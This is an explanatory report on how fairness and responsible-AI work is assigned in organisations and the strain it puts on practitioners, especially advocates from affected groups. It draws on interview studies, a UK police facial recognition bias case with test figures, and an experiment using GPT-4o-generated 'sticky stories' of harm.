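# Who carries fairness and ethics work in AI organisations, and the epistemic burden on practitioners from affected groups

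## Fairness work in AI development and the ways of assigning it

An AI system can treat some groups of people worse than others. It may make more mistakes about women than about men, reject more good applicants from one ethnic group than from another, or produce pictures that demean disabled people. Researchers call this unfairness, and fairness work means finding, measuring and reducing it, and explaining it to colleagues. Companies usually place this work under responsible AI, the industry's term for work on the fairness, transparency, accountability and safety of AI products.

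Most of what researchers know about this work comes from asking the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran a controlled experiment. The literature therefore describes practitioners' experiences well but offers much less evidence on which arrangements work better than others. Its geographic coverage is also uneven, with only nine studies including participants from Asia.

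### A police face search

Testers have measured in some detail the unfairness of a face-matching system that British police use. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, say from a doorbell camera, software from the company Cognitec compares the face with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and returns a list of possible matches. Officers must then check the candidates by eye and look for other evidence. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) of tests commissioned by the Home Office, the responsible ministry.

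A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection software checks 1,000 honest customers from group A and 1,000 from group B, and wrongly flags 20 in group A and 80 in group B. The false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, is 2% for A and 8% for B. The gap of 6 percentage points between the two rates is a fairness metric, and so is their ratio, 4. A gap of zero would mean that honest customers in both groups were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

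*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of police facial recognition software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who had no picture in a test database of about 180,000 images, so any match had to be wrong, and 3,513 searches for people who did have one. The software gives each candidate a similarity score, and its users can set a minimum score for a candidate to be returned.

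| Group | False-positive rate, threshold 0.8 | False-positive rate, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, a search for a Black person was more than a hundred times as likely to bring up a wrong face as a search for a white person. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A wrong match harms someone other than the person in the submitted photograph, because it adds a third person, whose custody picture is on file, to the list of candidates for a crime.

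### The tasks, in the order of a project

Fairness work begins with framing, when developers decide which problem to give a computer, which data will represent it and what will count as a right answer. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that these choices carry ethical weight even though teams tend to treat them as technical. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Some features of escort advertisements that developers take as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and proposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A system that relies on such signs will cast suspicion on sex workers and migrants, and later tuning cannot fully undo that. Software engineers have begun to treat fairness as part of specifying a system. Boufaied and Nguyen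 (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, asked 26 practitioners across 23 countries how they turn fairness concerns into requirements early in a project.

Next, somebody has to choose which groups to compare and by what metric. The National Physical Laboratory picked Asian, Black and white people because they are the largest groups both in the national population and in police arrest records. That is a sensible reason, but it means the ethnic comparison leaves out 24 of the 401 volunteers who supplied test photographs, because they described themselves as of mixed or other ethnicity.

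The choice of metric matters just as much. At a threshold of 0.9, the police software shows no gap between groups in false positives, but its rate of finding the right person is still 11 percentage points higher for Asian people than for Black people. Which gap deserves attention depends on who is harmed by each error. The laboratory's own standard allows for this by accepting a difference if it is inconsequential, in real use, for the people whose data the system handles. No formula can decide what is inconsequential, and many practitioners are poorly equipped to decide it themselves. Deng and colleagues describe interviews in which people ran every metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify calling the model fair.

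Fairness testing requires data in which each person's group is known. The laboratory could recruit volunteers who stated their own ethnicity and consented to the use of their pictures. Companies often face restrictions on collecting such information about their users, which makes it hard to find participants from marginalised communities. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, many teams in the early studies ran no fairness tests, or ran them only after a public scandal or because one developer happened to notice something. Studies since 2023 more often describe standing in-house procedures. Systems that generate text or images have made testing harder, because they can produce a vast range of outputs and it is often unclear which groups an output affects.

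To fix a gap between groups, engineers can change the training data, the training procedure, or the way the system uses the model's output. A popular shortcut is to delete the sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the data. This tends to fail because other data, such as a first name or shopping history, carries much of the same information, and because the team can no longer check for a gap without the attribute.

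The police tried a fix at the output end by raising the threshold. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the episode from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, their coordinating body, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The order lasted about a month, until forces got it reversed by complaining that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

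It is hard to tell from those two figures how much real detective work the police lost, since some of the vanished matches were presumably wrong. In the laboratory's test, the software still found the right person in about 92% of cases at a threshold of 0.9, but the test photographs were mostly good, and pictures from actual investigations vary more in quality. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the threshold now in use.

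Documenting means recording the data, design choices, test results and known limits so that later teams, customers and regulators can check them. A common format is the model card, a short standard sheet that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, where possible for each group. The police case illustrates what happens without disclosure. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, complained that the regulator had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had already known for more than a year.

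Someone has to monitor a system after its release. In companies this can mean collecting users' complaints and logging the failures they reveal in an internal database. In the police case, the Home Office relied on officers' manual checks to catch wrong matches and bought a replacement algorithm for testing in 2026, while the police reissued their training and guidance on those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a news site's summary of a Guardian story, reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know they were supposed to treat a match as a lead and not as evidence. It also reports that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. That month, the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog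 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Persuading, teaching and what employers count

All of these tasks depend on other people's cooperation, and getting it is also work. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. Data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought about what customers would experience, and the two groups could mean different things by "fairness".

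One product manager turned some regular team meetings into sessions where the whole team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives. A data scientist in healthcare wrote a glossary with user researchers to explain the metrics through real situations. Another product manager always brought numbers to meetings with engineers as a "trick to communicate", but doubted that numbers were the best way to represent fairness. The sample is small and limited to people committed enough to take part, so it shows what this labour involves but not how common it is.

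One machine-learning engineer in that study kept getting the same questions from colleagues and wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time. Her company later used it to train new employees. This is a nearly pure example of invisible work, meaning work that others depend on but that appears in no job description, plan or review.

What a company records depends largely on performance evaluations, the periodic reviews that decide an employee's rating, pay and promotion, and on the written targets by which it judges teams and staff. These targets are called OKRs (objectives and key results) and KPIs (key performance indicators). A KPI for fairness might be the share of products that a team has tested for error gaps before launch. In the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, most organisations' annual evaluations left out fairness work. But the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues cites recent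 studies in which good documentation of model evaluations had become part of some practitioners' KPIs.

### How the question of who should do it arose

Most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI around 2018, according to the 2026 review. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and other bodies published many sets of AI principles. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of 84. The principles mostly agreed at a high level but gave product teams little guidance on what to do day to day. Rakova and colleagues point out that corporate privacy and diversity efforts had followed the same sequence, in which companies adopted principles, then created dedicated roles, and then faced doubts about whether costly processes were achieving anything beyond appearances.

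In the earlier studies, fairness work typically started with an advocate (some sources say "champion"), an employee who pushes for it out of conviction, with or without a formal role. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised posts for engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have a dedicated team whose formal job is fairness or responsible AI across the organisation. Many of these posts are insecure. In 2022 and 2023 several large companies, including Twitter and Microsoft, cut teams they had set up only a few years earlier.

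That history led to disagreement about who should do the work. One answer is to let committed advocates lead, since they started much of it, and to give them more support. Another is to give it to a dedicated team with the expertise and authority to act across the company. Many practitioners would rather make it part of everyone's job, done in paid time; the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped to see responsible AI practices in all parts of their organisations. The most sceptical answer is that companies will not share the burden until regulators, customers or the public force them to.

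Scholars disagree partly about what has gone wrong. Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish those who attribute the problem to practitioners' ethical awareness and judgement from those who attribute it to organisations' structures and priorities. The first view leads naturally to training and good people as remedies, and the second to rules, budgets and law. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews suggest that neither is enough, because even people with ethical commitments notice some harms and miss others, depending on their profession and the institution they work in.

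Each of these answers also raises the question of what an employer may ask of practitioners from affected groups, meaning groups that AI systems often treat worse, for example by race, gender, disability, sexuality or class. These practitioners may recognise a harm that their colleagues overlook, but they may also end up as everyone else's unpaid teachers, which some scholars call an epistemic burden. The engineer who wrote the crash course told Deng and colleagues that, as a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing her colleagues on why fairness should come first.

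## Who does the work now and what it costs them

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues asked 26 practitioners at 19 organisations how they came to do responsible AI work and how their employers treated it. Fourteen ran their initiatives alone. Eleven did the work outside their official jobs. The other 15 held official roles related to responsible AI, and seven of them had moved from another post in the same organisation, most often in project management.

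Several interviewees said their concerns got a hearing because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had also seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny. In several cases, an organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release. The volunteers did this work without extra pay and far beyond their job descriptions, and some risked their careers to do it.

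Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, found a similar reliance on individuals a few years later. Between April and June 2022 they interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations, and all but one worked for a US-based employer. Eight had started or experienced what they call bottom-up efforts, in which employees raise responsible AI within their own teams. In a top-down structure, management chooses the values and passes them down.

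Bottom-up efforts burden a few people but let them choose the issues that matter for their product, while top-down structures spare individuals from campaigning but give them little say. An engineer who worked on software for analysing conversations supposed that discussions about values had taken place "above my pay grade" and that someone had settled the ethical questions before the project arrived.

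Many of the people who did this work did not build models themselves. Varanasi and Goyal found that the burden fell mainly on user-experience researchers (who study how people use a product), designers, ethicists, and product and project managers. One user-experience researcher at a financial firm explained that because the role represents users' needs, they had to tell the team when users' behaviour revealed a problem and suggest improvements.

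Companies have created many official posts since 2019, but informal labour continues. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies and found that volunteers and contractors did a significant share of the work. In a 2026 review, Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners often still lack the training and organisational support to do the work well.

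### Bridging and piggybacking

A designer or project manager who wants a fairer product has to win over the colleagues who control the data and the code. Deng and colleagues (2023) studied how people do this by interviewing 17 practitioners and then running five workshops, in which 12 people (six of them new to the study) compared their experiences across companies.

Much of the effort went into bridging, which means translating between roles so that a team can act on fairness. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 60 of the applicants in A and 30 of those in B would repay it. A flawless model lends to exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds, a fairness metric that requires equal error rates across groups. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, by 30 percentage points. A data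 scientist could call this model fair while a designer who had talked to rejected customers called it unfair, and each would be right under a standard definition. Somebody has to notice that the two mean different things by fairness.

Participants in the 2023 study did this in many ways. One designer brought a deck of cards with about a hundred questions on values and ethics to workshops, because colleagues new to the topic did not know what to discuss. Others organised company-wide hackathons, a format engineers already knew and liked, for teams starting work on fairness or transparency. A product manager annotated the company's abstract fairness guidelines with examples for a product that detects the sentiment of a text. A subject-matter expert realised that some colleagues had never heard of representational harms, the ways a system can stereotype, demean or erase a group, and decided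 to check what people understood before discussing any fix.

Other participants relied on piggybacking, which means attaching fairness work to a process that already has support. One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams check their features for racial bias, and the company had rejected it several times. The company took privacy very seriously, however, and required each team to complete a privacy impact assessment, a ten-question form, before releasing any AI feature. A teammate suggested adding fairness questions to that form. Because it was already compulsory, nobody needed persuading to fill it in, and people from other teams began to get in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

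The data scientist was pleased but doubted that the arrangement could last, and wanted senior leaders to give fairness work its own resources. Smaller firms may also be unable to use the tactic. All the participants who piggybacked on privacy procedures worked at companies with more than 25,000 employees, and a firm of fifty people may have no such procedures.

People also made use of engineers' liking for numbers. One product manager started scoring features from 1 to 10, so that a feature without any analysis of fairness or explainability would get a low score. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Another product manager found that numbers helped a great deal in talking to data scientists, but admitted that numbers left out much of what matters about fairness and were often inaccurate proxies for harm.

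Piggybacking avoids the need for persuasion, but it presumably does little to reduce the work. Someone still has to write the extra questions, read the answers and follow them up, and a company that accepts the questions as part of a privacy form has no particular reason to budget for that.

Deng and colleagues relate these efforts to what the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss called invisible work. Co-workers saw the workshop or the document but not the hours behind it. The engineer who wrote her company's crash course on fairness said that keeping such material up to date with the research could take several major revisions in a week. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist on the team asked whether they had not already done that and got the answer. Co-workers who expect one workshop to settle the matter will see later ones as a repetitive nuisance,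 although the product and its users may have changed.

### Moral stress in a city government

In *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) identified a cost of ethics work that more time and credit might not remove. They studied a major European city that had adopted a manifesto on the responsible use of data five years earlier. The city employed its own ethics experts, who had developed a toolkit and trained technical teams to use it. From autumn 2023 one of the researchers worked alongside two of those teams, in person for five weeks and online for three months before and after. The researcher helped develop a route planner for people with mobility impairments, conducted 13 formal interviews and sat in on 45 meetings. The published analysis concentrates on one team with five core members.

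At the training workshop, a team spells out what its project is about and whom it is for, then connects the manifesto's values to it. The members rate themselves on each value and list the risks that come with low ratings. Finally they choose ways to reduce those risks and write them up as a short brief to hang by their desks. The ethics experts recommend that each team then name an Ethics Owner from among its members to keep the process going. (In other studies an ethics owner usually leads such work across a whole company.)

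In this team the job went to a data scientist whom the researchers call Nadine. She turned ideas from the workshops into items on the backlog, the list from which the team chose its tasks every three weeks. Anything not on the list would not get done, so her wording mattered a great deal. When the team decided to plan for a user with more complicated access needs, she wrote into the task that a designer should take part, because she feared someone would forget. Caring about the work made it harder for her, and she said of the title Ethics Owner, "It feels heavy."

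Rattay and colleagues borrowed the idea of moral stress from research on managers and nurses. It means the anxiety and unrest that people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. A nurse, for example, may know what a patient needs but lack the time or authority to provide it. Researchers in those fields name heavy workloads, time pressure and unclear roles as the most common causes. But a person with a manageable workload can still suffer from moral stress if the right action is unclear or the decision belongs to someone else.

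The city team ran into both of these difficulties. It had built a computer-vision model to measure the usable width of pavements, so that wheelchair users would know where they could pass. The team later realised that the model could also detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, and that someone could use it to issue fines without making the pavements more accessible. One member, Paul, wondered whether they should have done the project at all. Nadine had a similar doubt about the route planner. She worried that a good app for avoiding obstacles would take pressure off the city departments that could remove them. The team could not ignore the question, even though it had no say over pavements.

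Managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, and the team kept asking whom it was for and why they were building it. Legal staff handled compliance with regulations, but the workshops had trained the team to notice problems that broke no rule. Team members could raise these problems, but a manager had the final sign-off. They eased the strain by reviewing one another's work and debating openly, but found nobody outside the team whose job was to deal with such worries.

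This was close to a best case. The team had training, in-house experts, good relations among its members and an employer that encouraged the work, yet its members still told the researcher they must be doing something wrong. Rattay and colleagues conclude that moral stress is an inevitable part of training people to notice ethical problems, and even a sign of growth. That is a strong claim to base on a single team, especially since the researchers identified moral stress while analysing their material and did not measure it. Still, the case makes it harder to believe that the strain of fairness work comes entirely from neglect. If a kind, well-organised team feels it too, paying people for their hours will solve only part of the problem.

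### How the burden builds up

Together, the studies suggest how a well-intentioned employee can end up overloaded. No researcher has followed one person through the whole process. The evidence for each step comes from different people at different organisations, and the order of the steps is partly an inference.

Fairness and ethics work often has no clear owner. One practitioner interviewed by Rakova and colleagues described raising something new at work and being met with the question "Whose job is this?" Many of the interviewees said responsible AI could be a taboo topic where they worked. Boufaied and Nguyen found that only 4 of their 26 practitioners reported management guiding or approving decisions about fairness. When managers give no direction, the work falls to whoever cares enough to take it up.

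Among the people who step in to do this work, Varanasi and Goyal distinguish those who act out of conviction, whom one programme manager called "vigilantes", from those who get the job because they are curious about the subject. One of the second group was a product manager at a medium-sized energy company. Nobody on the team thought responsible AI was important, but the manager had been reading about its principles out of personal interest. When a legal requirement seemed likely, colleagues did not want the additional work, and the manager took it on because "somebody had to do it".

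Once a person has taken on the work, colleagues come to rely on them. A technical manager in the same study had become "the face of privacy" for a team and had to bring both colleagues and outside partners up to the same standard. A content designer at a health technology company said that, about a month before publication, they would often find someone known to have done some responsible AI work and ask for the bare minimum that the principles required. Sometimes the answer was that it would take another month or much longer. The person known for such work may get the same question from every team that is about to release something.

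A research scientist in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues said that engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings, leaving the scientist to do most of the work of deciding on good practices for the team.

Employers give little credit for this work. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Most commonly, the interviewees said that their employers judged them on work that generated revenue, and those in product teams often had to reduce their results to clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. Preventing a harm doesn't visibly change these numbers. If a team stops a biased model before release, no customer complains and nothing appears in the accounts. Some practitioners tried to get round this by arguing that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.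 Deng and colleagues propose instead that companies include this work in their performance targets.

Varanasi and Goyal found that responsible AI work was hardest to absorb when the need for it arose late and without warning, for instance because academics had criticised a product or users had behaved unexpectedly. Practitioners then did this work at the expense of their own tasks. Ordinary jobs in the industry leave little time for it. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, a 2025 interview study of practitioners who build recommender systems at large technology companies, found that every participant spent 10% or less of their time on fairness.

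Most participants in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) were neutral about having more time for fairness work. An advocate who spends a day or two a week on it will probably stand out among such colleagues, and will get no credit for the extra time under a product team's targets.

An engineer in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues felt responsible for holding the whole team to account for fairness, a duty that would normally lie with someone in charge. For someone who feels this responsible, the team's refusal to run a test because of a deadline can feel like a personal failure. The evidence for this step is thinner than for the others. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress, and the interviewers noticed a change of tone when the conversation turned to ethical tensions and accountability. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation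 based on interviews with nine practitioners, describes an "ethical fatigue" that comes from raising fairness again and again and may lead people to withdraw.

Two of the practitioners in Varanasi and Goyal's study gave up their responsible AI duties because they could not keep combining such unpredictable work with their own jobs. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, about a year after the interviews. Their reasons are unknown, and some turnover in a year is normal anywhere.

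The best-known accounts of burnout appear in *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, a story for MIT Technology Review (Heikkilä, 2022). Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team. After two years at the company she was having regular breakdowns, which had never happened to her before. A conversation with a therapist helped her see that she had burned out, and she took medical leave. Abhishek Gupta, a consultant who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in responsible AI teams.

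*Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), a summary of the story by the privacy association IAPP, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who then directed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team: "I burned out really hard at one point." Chowdhury was also one of the four researchers behind the 2019 interviews. Some companies had begun to offer these teams extra pay and mental health support.

Mitchell and Chowdhury both led teams officially responsible for fairness and ethics work. Their accounts therefore cannot show what happens to unpaid volunteers, but they suggest that a formal post does not protect people from the last part of the process.

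The work does not go badly for everyone who takes it on. Seven of the 15 official role-holders in the 2019 interviews had transferred from other work, and most of the 15 liked being able to shape their own roles. The programme manager who spoke of vigilantes had started as one, taking responsibility for responsible AI in a single team, and soon began helping team members come together and share their values. In a few organisations, advocates persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, which sometimes made it easier to get resources.

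Teams have also tried to share the work before it falls to one person. Varanasi and Goyal describe a data scientist at a start-up who organised a panel on explainability so that colleagues could hear how charities and government understood it. An engineer working on healthcare in India took the team to visit the communities that would use the product, and colleagues who had been passive in earlier discussions began to contribute. Some large companies ran office hours where teams could discuss a disagreement with an expert for half an hour. Varanasi and Goyal did not test whether these tactics reduced the burden, but teams can at least use them early, before anyone has taken on the work.

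### How common the pattern is

Nobody knows how many fairness advocates go through this. The 2019 figure of 11 volunteers among 26 practitioners comes from a sample too small to give a precise estimate. Rakova and colleagues did not draw those 26 people at random from everyone who does responsible AI work. Even if they had, the true share of volunteers could plausibly lie anywhere between about a quarter and three-fifths.

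| Study | Participants | How the researchers found them | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people, 21 of them in the US | Referrals from other interviewees | People outside these networks |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | 23 people, 15 of them in the US | Direct contacts, social media, referrals | People who signed up and then dropped out |
| Varanasi and Goyal | 23 people, nearly all with US-based employers | A recruitment agency, using quotas | People who never took an interest in responsible AI |
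| Rattay and colleagues | One city team of five | An invitation from the city | Teams that gave up on the toolkit |

If the work drives people out, interviews with those who still do it will understate the damage. But practitioners with a grievance may also be keener to talk to a researcher, which would overstate it. The 2023 study lost most of its respondents during the second round of recruitment. Of the 42 people who responded, 19 answered the email about scheduling and 6 took part. Deng and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity of the topic put people off, although it was also hard to find a time that suited several busy people at different companies.

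Most of the evidence is also self-reported. None of these researchers checked their participants' accounts against timesheets, evaluation forms or promotion records. Rattay and colleagues came closest to an independent view, since one of them watched the team at work for weeks, but that team worked in a public body, not a company. People may misjudge how much time a frustrating task takes or why a manager passed them over. However, practitioners at different companies, interviewed by different researchers several years apart, gave similar accounts of evaluations and uncredited teaching. Individual exaggeration is unlikely to explain that agreement.

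A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group. Plenty of employees take on work that their employers do not reward, such as mentoring, writing documentation or organising events, and some of them burn out. Deng and colleagues point to earlier research on "privacy champions", who push for privacy in software teams and also struggle with competing priorities and poor tools. Any cause without a target attached may wear out its volunteers, not just fairness. The city team's experience suggests that the moral weight of fairness work could make it harder to set aside than documentation, but only a study of both could confirm that.

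Such a study would not be difficult to design. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) measured burnout among software developers adopting generative AI tools by asking how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with four statements about exhaustion, the manageability of their workload, loss of interest in the work, and insecurity about their future. None of the studies of fairness practitioners described here used such a scale. Researchers could put the same four statements to volunteers, members of dedicated teams, and colleagues in similar jobs who do no fairness work. If they asked everyone again a year later and traced those who had left, they would also learn whether the work had driven people out.

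## The view that committed advocates should lead

The argument for keeping advocates in the lead, with proper support, begins with the fact that no policy can spell out how it applies to every product. Suppose a company requires its products to work about equally well for all groups of users, and one of its teams is building software that transcribes meetings. Someone has to decide whether the groups that matter here are men and women, speakers with different accents, or people who stammer, then find recordings to test and judge how large a gap in accuracy should delay the launch. The company could write detailed rules for transcription, but the next team will be building something else. *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) argues that companies with formal policies therefore still need responsible AI (RAI) advocates, who use their own expertise or that of people they know to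 work out what a general rule means for a particular product.

The other half of the argument is that people who care about fairness will keep asking questions after a fairness form is complete, while people who only have to fill it in can do the minimum. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes staff doing the minimum at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training modules and coached people in using them. The researchers observed meetings and interviewed staff there in 2023. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the parts on fairness. Another team completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the immediate answer was that there were none.

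The episode also raises a problem for the view it supports. The governance team was committed and worked hard to help, but others did not come to share its commitment. If advocates are to lead, they need to be able to win over colleagues who do not share their concern.

### How advocates win cooperation

Duran and colleagues interviewed 22 self-described advocates, nearly all at large multinational technology companies. Eight had responsible AI in their official job descriptions. Six did formal work, such as training and advising product teams, as volunteers. The other eight had no formal role in responsible AI and spoke up when an issue arose. The researchers identified five difficulties the advocates faced and 14 strategies for dealing with them. The main strategies are in the table.

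| Difficulty | What advocates did |
|---|---|
| Colleagues had barely heard of responsible AI | Spoke up in meetings, told stories of real failures, fitted the message to each audience |
| Colleagues knew the principles but saw no link to their own product | Pointed to commercial benefits, company policies, or values the team already held |
| Colleagues saw advocates as obstacles | Offered help, stressed shared goals, avoided the term "responsible AI" |
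| Nobody was sure whether a product had a problem | Consulted people in several roles, wrote short documents for the team concerned |
| Nobody was sure how to fix a problem | Accepted partial improvements, asked their networks for advice |

Much of an advocate's skill lies in knowing the audience. One advocate showed executives a table of about 50 rows that rated the company's progress as crawl, walk or run, a scale they already used. Every row was red and marked "crawl". When the executives asked how to get to "walk", the advocate had a timeline and staffing requirements ready. A product team thought of responsible AI as extra work until another advocate pointed out that it was already doing some by choosing not to run AI on confidential emails, which protected privacy.

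Company policies made this easier, since advocates could point to a review that a product had to pass before release. But many used that power sparingly. One compared a policy to a hammer and said an advocate should tap the nail until it stays in place, then let someone else take over.

Others dropped the vocabulary altogether. One found that some colleagues would rather campaign against a "responsible AI workshop" than do the task, so asked them instead to imagine how the product might go wrong in a year and how they could reduce the risk. This seems a sensible way to get the work done, but it may also hide it, and an employer will struggle to credit somebody for fairness work that they deliberately describe as something else.

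One advocate in the study found that the company's general guidance left product teams with many questions, and that it was sometimes quicker to spend an afternoon writing a page for one team. Another said that sympathetic managers also need something tangible, such as a short slide deck, to make the case to their own superiors.

Several advocates argued that fairness makes commercial sense because customers value responsible products. This strategy has clear limits. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use the argument with senior managers, but that many thought it led to superficial compliance more often than to real change. It is also weakest when the people harmed are not customers, such as strangers whom a police face search wrongly returns as possible matches.

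Personal stories carry a different risk. One advocate who grew up in East Africa could spot cultural gaps that colleagues missed, and found that describing this experience sometimes made an impact. Early in their career, the advocate gave an executive a presentation focused on what customers wanted, but the executive kept returning to race and took the presentation as a claim that the company's technology was racist.

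The researchers relied on the advocates' own accounts and did not interview the colleagues the advocates were trying to persuade, so the study gives a good idea of what advocates try but a much weaker one of how often it works. Sixteen of the 22 advocates worked at the same company as two of the researchers, and Passi and Vorvoreanu both list Microsoft as their affiliation. That connection probably made people more candid about a sensitive subject, but one company's culture shapes most of the evidence. The six people from other organisations described very similar problems, which is reassuring, although the researchers found them through referrals.

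### The price of caring

The advocates described their work as very draining emotionally, which matches wider accounts of burnout in responsible AI. One said the strain came from preparing a plan as a volunteer, making the case for it, and then asking for resources and hearing no "over and over again". Some took each refusal personally because they had chosen the cause. People with official roles had more standing but still faced refusals and small budgets. Several advocates wondered how long they could go on.

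This complicates the argument from motivation. Conviction keeps people going after an ordinary employee would have stopped, but it also makes failure hurt more.

Relying on advocates also affects which teams get help, because fairness work then gets done where there are advocates and they are welcome. One advocate had found it so draining to work with people who did not care about fairness that they now spent most of their limited time with people who did. This is a reasonable way to protect oneself, but if many advocates do the same, the teams least interested in fairness will get the least attention, and some of those teams may be building the riskiest products.

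Duran and colleagues conclude that advocacy is "here to stay" but unsustainable in its current form. They think companies will need it until ordinary product teams know how to find, measure, reduce and monitor risks on their own.

### Reaching colleagues who are not advocates

After watching the data scientists ignore their templates, Nahar and colleagues looked for something that would engage them. They suspected that people had become numb to famous cases, such as biased hiring software, and believed fairness was only about race and gender. A team whose product had no obvious connection to either could then conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

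Their alternative was the "sticky story", a short account of an unexpected harm that the reader's own project might cause. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule repairs to its lifts. Only one employee uses the accessibility lift, so the system learns to delay its repairs. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the employee for hours.

The researchers built software that writes such stories with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A developer describes the system and its purpose, and the model lists people the system could affect, including some the developer would probably overlook. For a film recommendation service, these might be producers whose income depends on whether the service shows their films. The software combines these people with different kinds of harm, writes a story for each combination, replaces predictable stories with stranger ones, and selects two of the most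 severe.

For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o for stories of harm with a single plain prompt. After checking the model's judgements against a person's, they used it to grade both sets. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of the plain ones. The sticky stories did slightly worse on relevance, at 89% against 98%, because some were too dramatic to relate to easily.

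To test the stories, the researchers needed practitioners who were not already interested in fairness. Such people rarely volunteer for a study about it, so the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general and screened the replies. They classed only five of the 29 people with usable results as advocates. Each participant first looked for possible harms in their own project without any stories. They then did a similar task for a different fairness goal, this time with either plain or sticky stories, assigned at random.

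| Stories shown in the second task | Average minutes, first task | Average minutes, second task | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.4 |

People who saw sticky stories spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the effect, because this group happened to be quicker on the first task. But they also spent twice as long on the second task as people who saw plain stories, and the difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for each person's time on the first task. The two kinds of story were about the same length, so reading time alone cannot explain the difference.

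The last column shows that people with sticky stories also thought of more kinds of harm, which matters because more time could simply mean more confusion. Some of these harms may have come straight from the stories, which the software had designed to cover unusual cases. However, only people with plain stories tried to copy the stories out as their answers.

One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying they did not really believe in responsible AI. They spent two minutes on the first task and recorded no harms. They found the sticky stories implausible at first, then conceded that a model like theirs could overfit to English and work poorly on other codebases. By the end, they said they had not known such problems counted as responsible AI.

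The five advocates did about equally well with either kind of story, and most thought carefully about whatever they read. This fits the idea that conviction by itself helps people think carefully, though five people are too few to establish it.

Nobody knows whether the effect lasts. The researchers wrote to 25 participants two months later and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described specific changes, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, while the three who had seen plain stories had done little. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply. The sessions were also unlike ordinary work because a researcher was present and participants talked aloud throughout. Nahar and colleagues suggest putting the stories into checklists and model cards so that developers see them repeatedly, but have not tested whether the surprise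 wears off.

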